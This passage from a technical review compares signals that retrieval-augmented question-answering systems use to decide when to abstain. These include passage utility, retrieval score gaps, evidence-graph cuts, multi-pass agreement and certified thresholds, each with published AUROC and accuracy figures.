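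The network learns to predict a passage's utility from the question and the passage. For a new question, it scores the five retrieved passages, and the system uses the highest score as its confidence. The training data in effect records how single-passage branches performed, so the system does not have to run those branches for each new question.

The researchers compared this score with semantic entropy over ten answers sampled from the same five passages. They also tested *p(true)*, for which they showed the model its main answer with the ten samples and asked whether the main answer was true. *p(true)* therefore already combines sampling with the model's own judgement. The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

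| Dataset | Semantic entropy | p(true) | Passage utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| WebQuestions | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| PopQA | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| RefuNQ | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

RefuNQ is the most relevant dataset for retrieval misses because it includes questions about things that do not exist, which no passage can answer. On this dataset, differences among the sampled answers were a poor indicator of which answers were wrong, while the predicted utility of the passages was about as informative as on the other datasets. However, invented names may be easier to recognise than a missing document about something real, so the advantage of predicted utility could be smaller in cases like Julka's question about the Osireion.

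The researchers trained a separate network for each model and dataset, using questions with known answers. When they ranked the training passages only by how strongly they supported the model's answer, the average AUROC fell from about 0.80 to 0.72. Training on whether a passage leads the model to a right answer therefore works better than training on whether it supports the model's answer, probably because a passage can also support a wrong answer.

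The experiments covered only questions with short answers, which a single passage can often supply. Taking the highest utility among the passages may not work for questions that need several of them. In the Anticimex example, a passage naming the parent company would be useful even if the system never found where that company is headquartered. The researchers did not combine passage utility with disagreement, so the gain from using both is unknown.

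### Scores from the search itself

Every search already scores its passages, and some systems abstain when the top score is too low. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (*The Magnitude Mirage*, 2026) found that this barely works on questions that require reasoning. In dense search, a document on the right subject can score highly even if it doesn't meet a condition in the question, such as a date.

They suggest using the gap between the top score and the 25th instead. Suppose the top document scores 0.85 for two questions. If the 25th document scores 0.83 for the first question, the search has found many documents that look equally good, and the right one may not be among them. If the 25th scores 0.60 for the second question, the top document stands out.

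The test ran 14 retrievers on 1,384 questions from BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes reasoning. Qwen3.6-27B was told never to refuse and answered each question from the top five documents, and GPT-4o graded the answers. For detecting wrong answers, the top score had an average AUROC of 0.513, almost exactly chance, and the gap had an average of 0.573. The table shows the selective accuracy of each score, averaged over the retrievers.

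| Coverage | Top score | Gap between top and 25th |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

The gap was better at predicting whether the search had found at least one relevant document, with an AUROC of 0.605 to 0.653 on BRIGHT for the retrievers in that test. Some of this information is lost by the time the model answers, because a model can misread a relevant document or answer correctly without one.

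Several score features together can be more informative than one alone. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) uses logistic regression to predict whether the top five passages include everything needed to answer a multi-step question. The regression uses up to nine features, including the top score, its lead over the next passage and the length of the question. On MuSiQue, a search pipeline that reranked passages with a language model missed at least one needed passage for 39.5% of all questions, compared with 20.6% of the half with the highest predicted success.

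The top score was a better guide on some datasets than on BRIGHT. On HoVer, a set of claims for fact-checking, ranking by top score gave an average retrieval success rate of 0.839 over all levels of coverage, compared with 0.661 for a random order and 0.873 for the full regression. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with plain dense search, the top score gave 0.480, compared with 0.402 for a random order and 0.649 for the full regression. The most useful feature was the length of the question on MuSiQue and the average of the top three scores on HoVer.

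Bacellar did not generate answers, and neither study compared retrieval scores with disagreement between answers. An AUROC of 0.573 is weak for a signal used alone. But retrieval scores are available before the model answers, so they can differ between two questions even when all the sampled answers to each question agree. They also require no extra searches or model calls, so even a small gain might be worth having.

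### Links between the retrieved facts

In a graph, the system can also check the facts it left out. *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?* gives the example of asking which country Alice was born in. The system selects two facts, that Alice was born in Paris and that Paris is in France, and answers France. The retrieved material may contain other facts about Alice or Paris that it did not select.

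The paper's fixed rule, the *boundary cut*, adds up the weights of all links between selected and unselected facts. In the main experiment, a link joins facts about the same entity, and its weight depends on how similar they are. A total of zero means the system used every fact linked to its chain. A high total means the system left out a lot of related material, not that the facts contradict one another.

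The total was zero for 71 of 400 multi-step questions, and the system answered all 71 correctly. Of the 71 answers with the highest retrieval scores, 67.6% were correct. Averaged over all levels of coverage, selective accuracy was 0.785 for the boundary cut and 0.736 for the best retrieval score, with both ranking unfinished chains last.

Most of the benefit came from simply knowing whether the system had completed its chain and whether any linked facts were left over. In a repeat of the experiment, 84 chains broke before reaching an answer, and all 84 questions counted as wrong. Excluding these questions and those with a total of zero left 246, of which 63.0% were answered correctly. On these, the boundary cut had an average selective accuracy of only 0.600, slightly worse than a random order. An operator could therefore get much of the benefit by recording broken chains, as the search log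 in Julka's stress test did with empty results.

The rule also did worse than simpler scores on other kinds of graph. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, it scored 0.736 with links between consecutive sessions, while the best alternative scored 0.887. With links based on general similarity, the rule scored 0.682. A total of zero shows only that the retrieved facts contained nothing else linked to the chain, so the total can be zero even if the search missed a document that contradicts the answer.

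### Agreement between passes that read different passages

The film system described by Knafou and colleagues combines agreement with an evidence check more directly. Its model searches a collection of articles about films and records claims, each with a quotation from a passage. A separate program checks that the quotation exists and that it supports the claim. The system normally requires at least two passages with checked claims to support an answer, but one very strong passage is enough.

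The system runs three or four branches in sequence for each question, and each branch excludes the passages that earlier branches retrieved. This forces the branches to find different evidence, which could break retrieval-state lock-in. The method resembles Julka's proposal to hide the entity that dominated the first search. But if only one passage contains the answer, the branches that run after it is retrieved can't use it and may disagree with a correct answer.

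The passes are not fully independent, because a pass that can't find an answer may receive one from an earlier pass and adopt it if a passage supports it. Two matching answers may therefore come from a single line of reasoning.

The system was entered in a task that scored its confidence in each answer, not abstention. The table compares several ways of choosing an answer and assigning it a confidence from 0 to 100. The mean confidences can be calculated from the published scores.

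| Method | Wrong answers out of 64 | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 6 | 81 | 84 |
| Most confident answer from any pass | 5 | 85 | 65 |
| Summed agreement | 7 | 99 | 75 |
| Model chooses and rates the answer | 4 | 94 | 83 |
| Independent agreement | 4 | 79 | 38 |

With a single pass, the confidence had an AUROC of 0.463, slightly below chance, and 12 of the 13 answers with a confidence below 50 were right. This confidence depended mainly on how many passages had passed the evidence check. That number reflects how much the model had read, and an easy question may need only one or two passages.

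Summed agreement is a confidence-weighted vote, like the one Soudani and colleagues tested. On one question, two passes gave different answers, each with a confidence of 100. The pass with the wrong answer had submitted it twice. The system rejected the first submission, which had a confidence of 77.1, for lack of evidence and accepted the second. The sum included the rejected submission, so the wrong answer won by 177.1 to 100, and the system reported it with the maximum confidence of 100. With one vote per pass, the two answers would have tied, and the one with stronger support from its passages was right. A system that could abstain might reasonably have declined to answer.

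The researchers later wrote the independent-agreement rule to fix this. Each pass has one vote, or 0.35 of a vote if it adopted an earlier pass's answer. The confidence is 100 if at least two passes reached the selected answer independently, 50 if several passes proposed answers but no two reached the same one independently, and 0 if only one pass proposed anything. Mean confidence in wrong answers was 38 with this rule, compared with 75 with summed agreement. Asking the model to choose and rate an answer produced equally few errors, but its confidence in them was 83.

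A different signal, the length of the model's longest stretch of reasoning, required only one pass. It tended to be greater when the answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.707. The published scores imply that declining to answer the roughly half of questions with the longest reasoning would have raised accuracy on the rest from 91% to 97%, but would have withheld 26 right answers to avoid 5 wrong ones.

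Each of these comparisons is based on only four to seven wrong answers. Each of the six wrong answers from the first pass accounts for a sixth of its AUROC, so one question could move the AUROC from below chance to above it. The researchers also designed the later rules after examining the same 64 questions. The test also provides little evidence about retrieval misses, because for three of the five errors made by choosing the most confident answer, another team's system answered correctly from the passages this system had retrieved. In one of those three errors, the system said that Hannibal Lecter is associated with fava beans, although it had quoted the whole line about liver, fava beans and Chianti.

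### Certifying thresholds for two branches

However a system combines its signals, it needs a threshold for abstaining, and a threshold that works on the questions used to choose it can fail on new ones. Bacellar split 1,000 MuSiQue questions in half at random 2,000 times. On one half, Bacellar used a simple rule to choose the lowest threshold that kept the rate of retrieval failures among answered questions within a target. On the other half, the rate exceeded the target in 56% to 67% of splits, depending on the target. The rule yields a threshold that only just meets the target, often by luck.

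A stricter method, which requires statistical evidence that the true rate is within the target, missed the target in only 4% to 7% of the splits, but it answered fewer questions. With a target of 30%, average coverage fell from 80% to 64%. With a target of 20%, it fell from 51% to 9%, because in 60% of the splits the method could not certify any threshold from about 500 labelled questions.

*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of certification to a system with two branches. The system runs the closed-book branch first and returns that branch's answer if its uncertainty is at or below a threshold t₁. Otherwise, it runs the retrieval branch and returns that answer if its uncertainty is at or below a second threshold t₂. If neither passes, it abstains. By default, the uncertainty is the semantic entropy of several answers from the same branch. The system never compares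 the two branches' answers.

The method tests pairs of thresholds on labelled calibration questions. For each pair, it counts the accepted answers, M, and the wrong ones among them, K. It then computes the probability of K or fewer errors in M answers if the true error rate were equal to the target. If the target is 10% and a pair accepts 200 answers, the probability of 10 or fewer errors is 0.008, so observing 10 errors is strong evidence that the true rate is below 10%. With 15 errors, the probability is 0.14, so chance could easily explain the result even though the observed rate is only 7.5%.

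Testing many pairs makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. The method therefore starts with a total error allowance, such as 0.1, and gives all of it to one pair, chosen on a separate part of the calibration data. If that pair's probability is no higher than its allowance, the method certifies the pair and splits the allowance between its two neighbours, each of which loosens one threshold by a step. With 10 errors in 200, the pair passes and each neighbour receives 0.05. The method then tests the neighbours in the same way and continues outward. The system uses the certified pair that accepts the most calibration questions, and the chance that this pair's true error rate exceeds the target is at most 0.1.

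Jia and colleagues compared this with certifying a single branch. The table shows how many questions the system answered correctly at the strictest target tested on each dataset, averaged over random splits.

| Dataset and target error rate | Model | Closed-book only | Retrieval only | BalanceRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 11% | Llama 3.2 3B | 988 | 1,390 | 1,643 |
| TriviaQA, 11% | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,780 | 2,036 | 2,288 |
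| SQuAD v2, 11% | Llama 3.2 3B | None certified | 1,546 | 1,484 |
| SQuAD v2, 11% | Llama 3.1 8B | None certified | 1,803 | 1,784 |
| Natural Questions, 15% | Llama 3.2 3B | None certified | 489 | 447 |
| Natural Questions, 15% | Llama 3.1 8B | 158 | 734 | 709 |

Using both branches helped on TriviaQA, where the models could answer many questions from training alone. On the other two datasets, retrieval alone gave at least as many right answers at every target. A pair of thresholds that rejected nearly all closed-book answers would give almost the same results as retrieval alone, so the shortfall may result from searching over many pairs with limited calibration data.

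The two-branch system can still avoid some searches. On TriviaQA with a 15% target, Llama 3.1 8B answered 59% of the questions without retrieval. But the published efficiency comparison leaves out the repeated sampling needed to compute semantic entropy, so the total saving is smaller than it appears.

An optional second target limits how often the system uses retrieval, but it seems to count only the retrieval answers that the system accepts. With a limit of 20%, Llama 3.2 3B answered 53.2% of the TriviaQA questions from memory and 12.8% from documents. It abstained on the remaining 34% after trying retrieval. The system therefore used retrieval on 46.8% of the questions, more than twice the limit.

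Certification counts silent errors without identifying them. If a model often gives the same wrong answer from memory, those errors count toward K, and the method may have to reject every threshold for that branch. This probably explains some of the failures to certify the closed-book branch in the table. The method accepts other uncertainty scores, so an operator could use disagreement between the two branches as the score. The system would then have to run both branches on every question.

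The guarantee assumes that calibration questions and later questions come from the same distribution. If users start asking about different subjects, or the operator changes the document collection or the model, the true error rate can exceed the target. The guarantee also depends on the definition of a right answer in the calibration data. In the main experiments, an answer counted as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer, so an answer with the wrong date could pass.

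### When a signal changes its meaning between collections

Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, studied systems that merge the rankings from keyword and dense search. Merging usually improves the average result, but on 13% to 48% of queries, depending on the collection, even the best merging method ranked relevant documents lower than the better of the two searches did.

They tried to predict these failures from features that take little computation per query. Predictors trained and tested on the same collection had an average AUROC of 0.63 on new queries. When the predictors were trained on other collections, the average fell to 0.59, with a range from 0.49, about chance, to 0.74. The important features differed between collections. Some were associated with failure in one collection and success in another, depending on whether keyword or dense search was stronger in that collection.

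The meaning of disagreement between retrievers could change in the same way. When keyword and dense search both work well, unusually low overlap between their results may mean that a question is hard, but when keyword search is poor, it may only mean that dense search found the right documents and keyword search missed them. Chauhan and Agarwal measured rankings and did not generate answers, so how much this affects abstention remains untested.

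The same reversal can happen when the retriever changes. In the tests by Holdcroft and colleagues, the top score of one retriever, Qwen2, had an AUROC of 0.429, reliably below chance. When the system answered only the 10% of questions with the highest top scores, its accuracy fell from 65.8% to 39.1%.

Some combinations do transfer between datasets. Bacellar trained the regression on MuSiQue and applied it to 2WikiMultiHopQA, where its average success rate over all levels of coverage was 0.942, compared with 0.947 for one trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA itself. But ranking the questions by length alone also scored 0.947 there. Both datasets consist of multi-step questions over Wikipedia, and the search pipeline was the same. An operator with a less similar collection would need labelled questions from it to check whether higher values of each signal predict correct or incorrect answers before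 setting a threshold.
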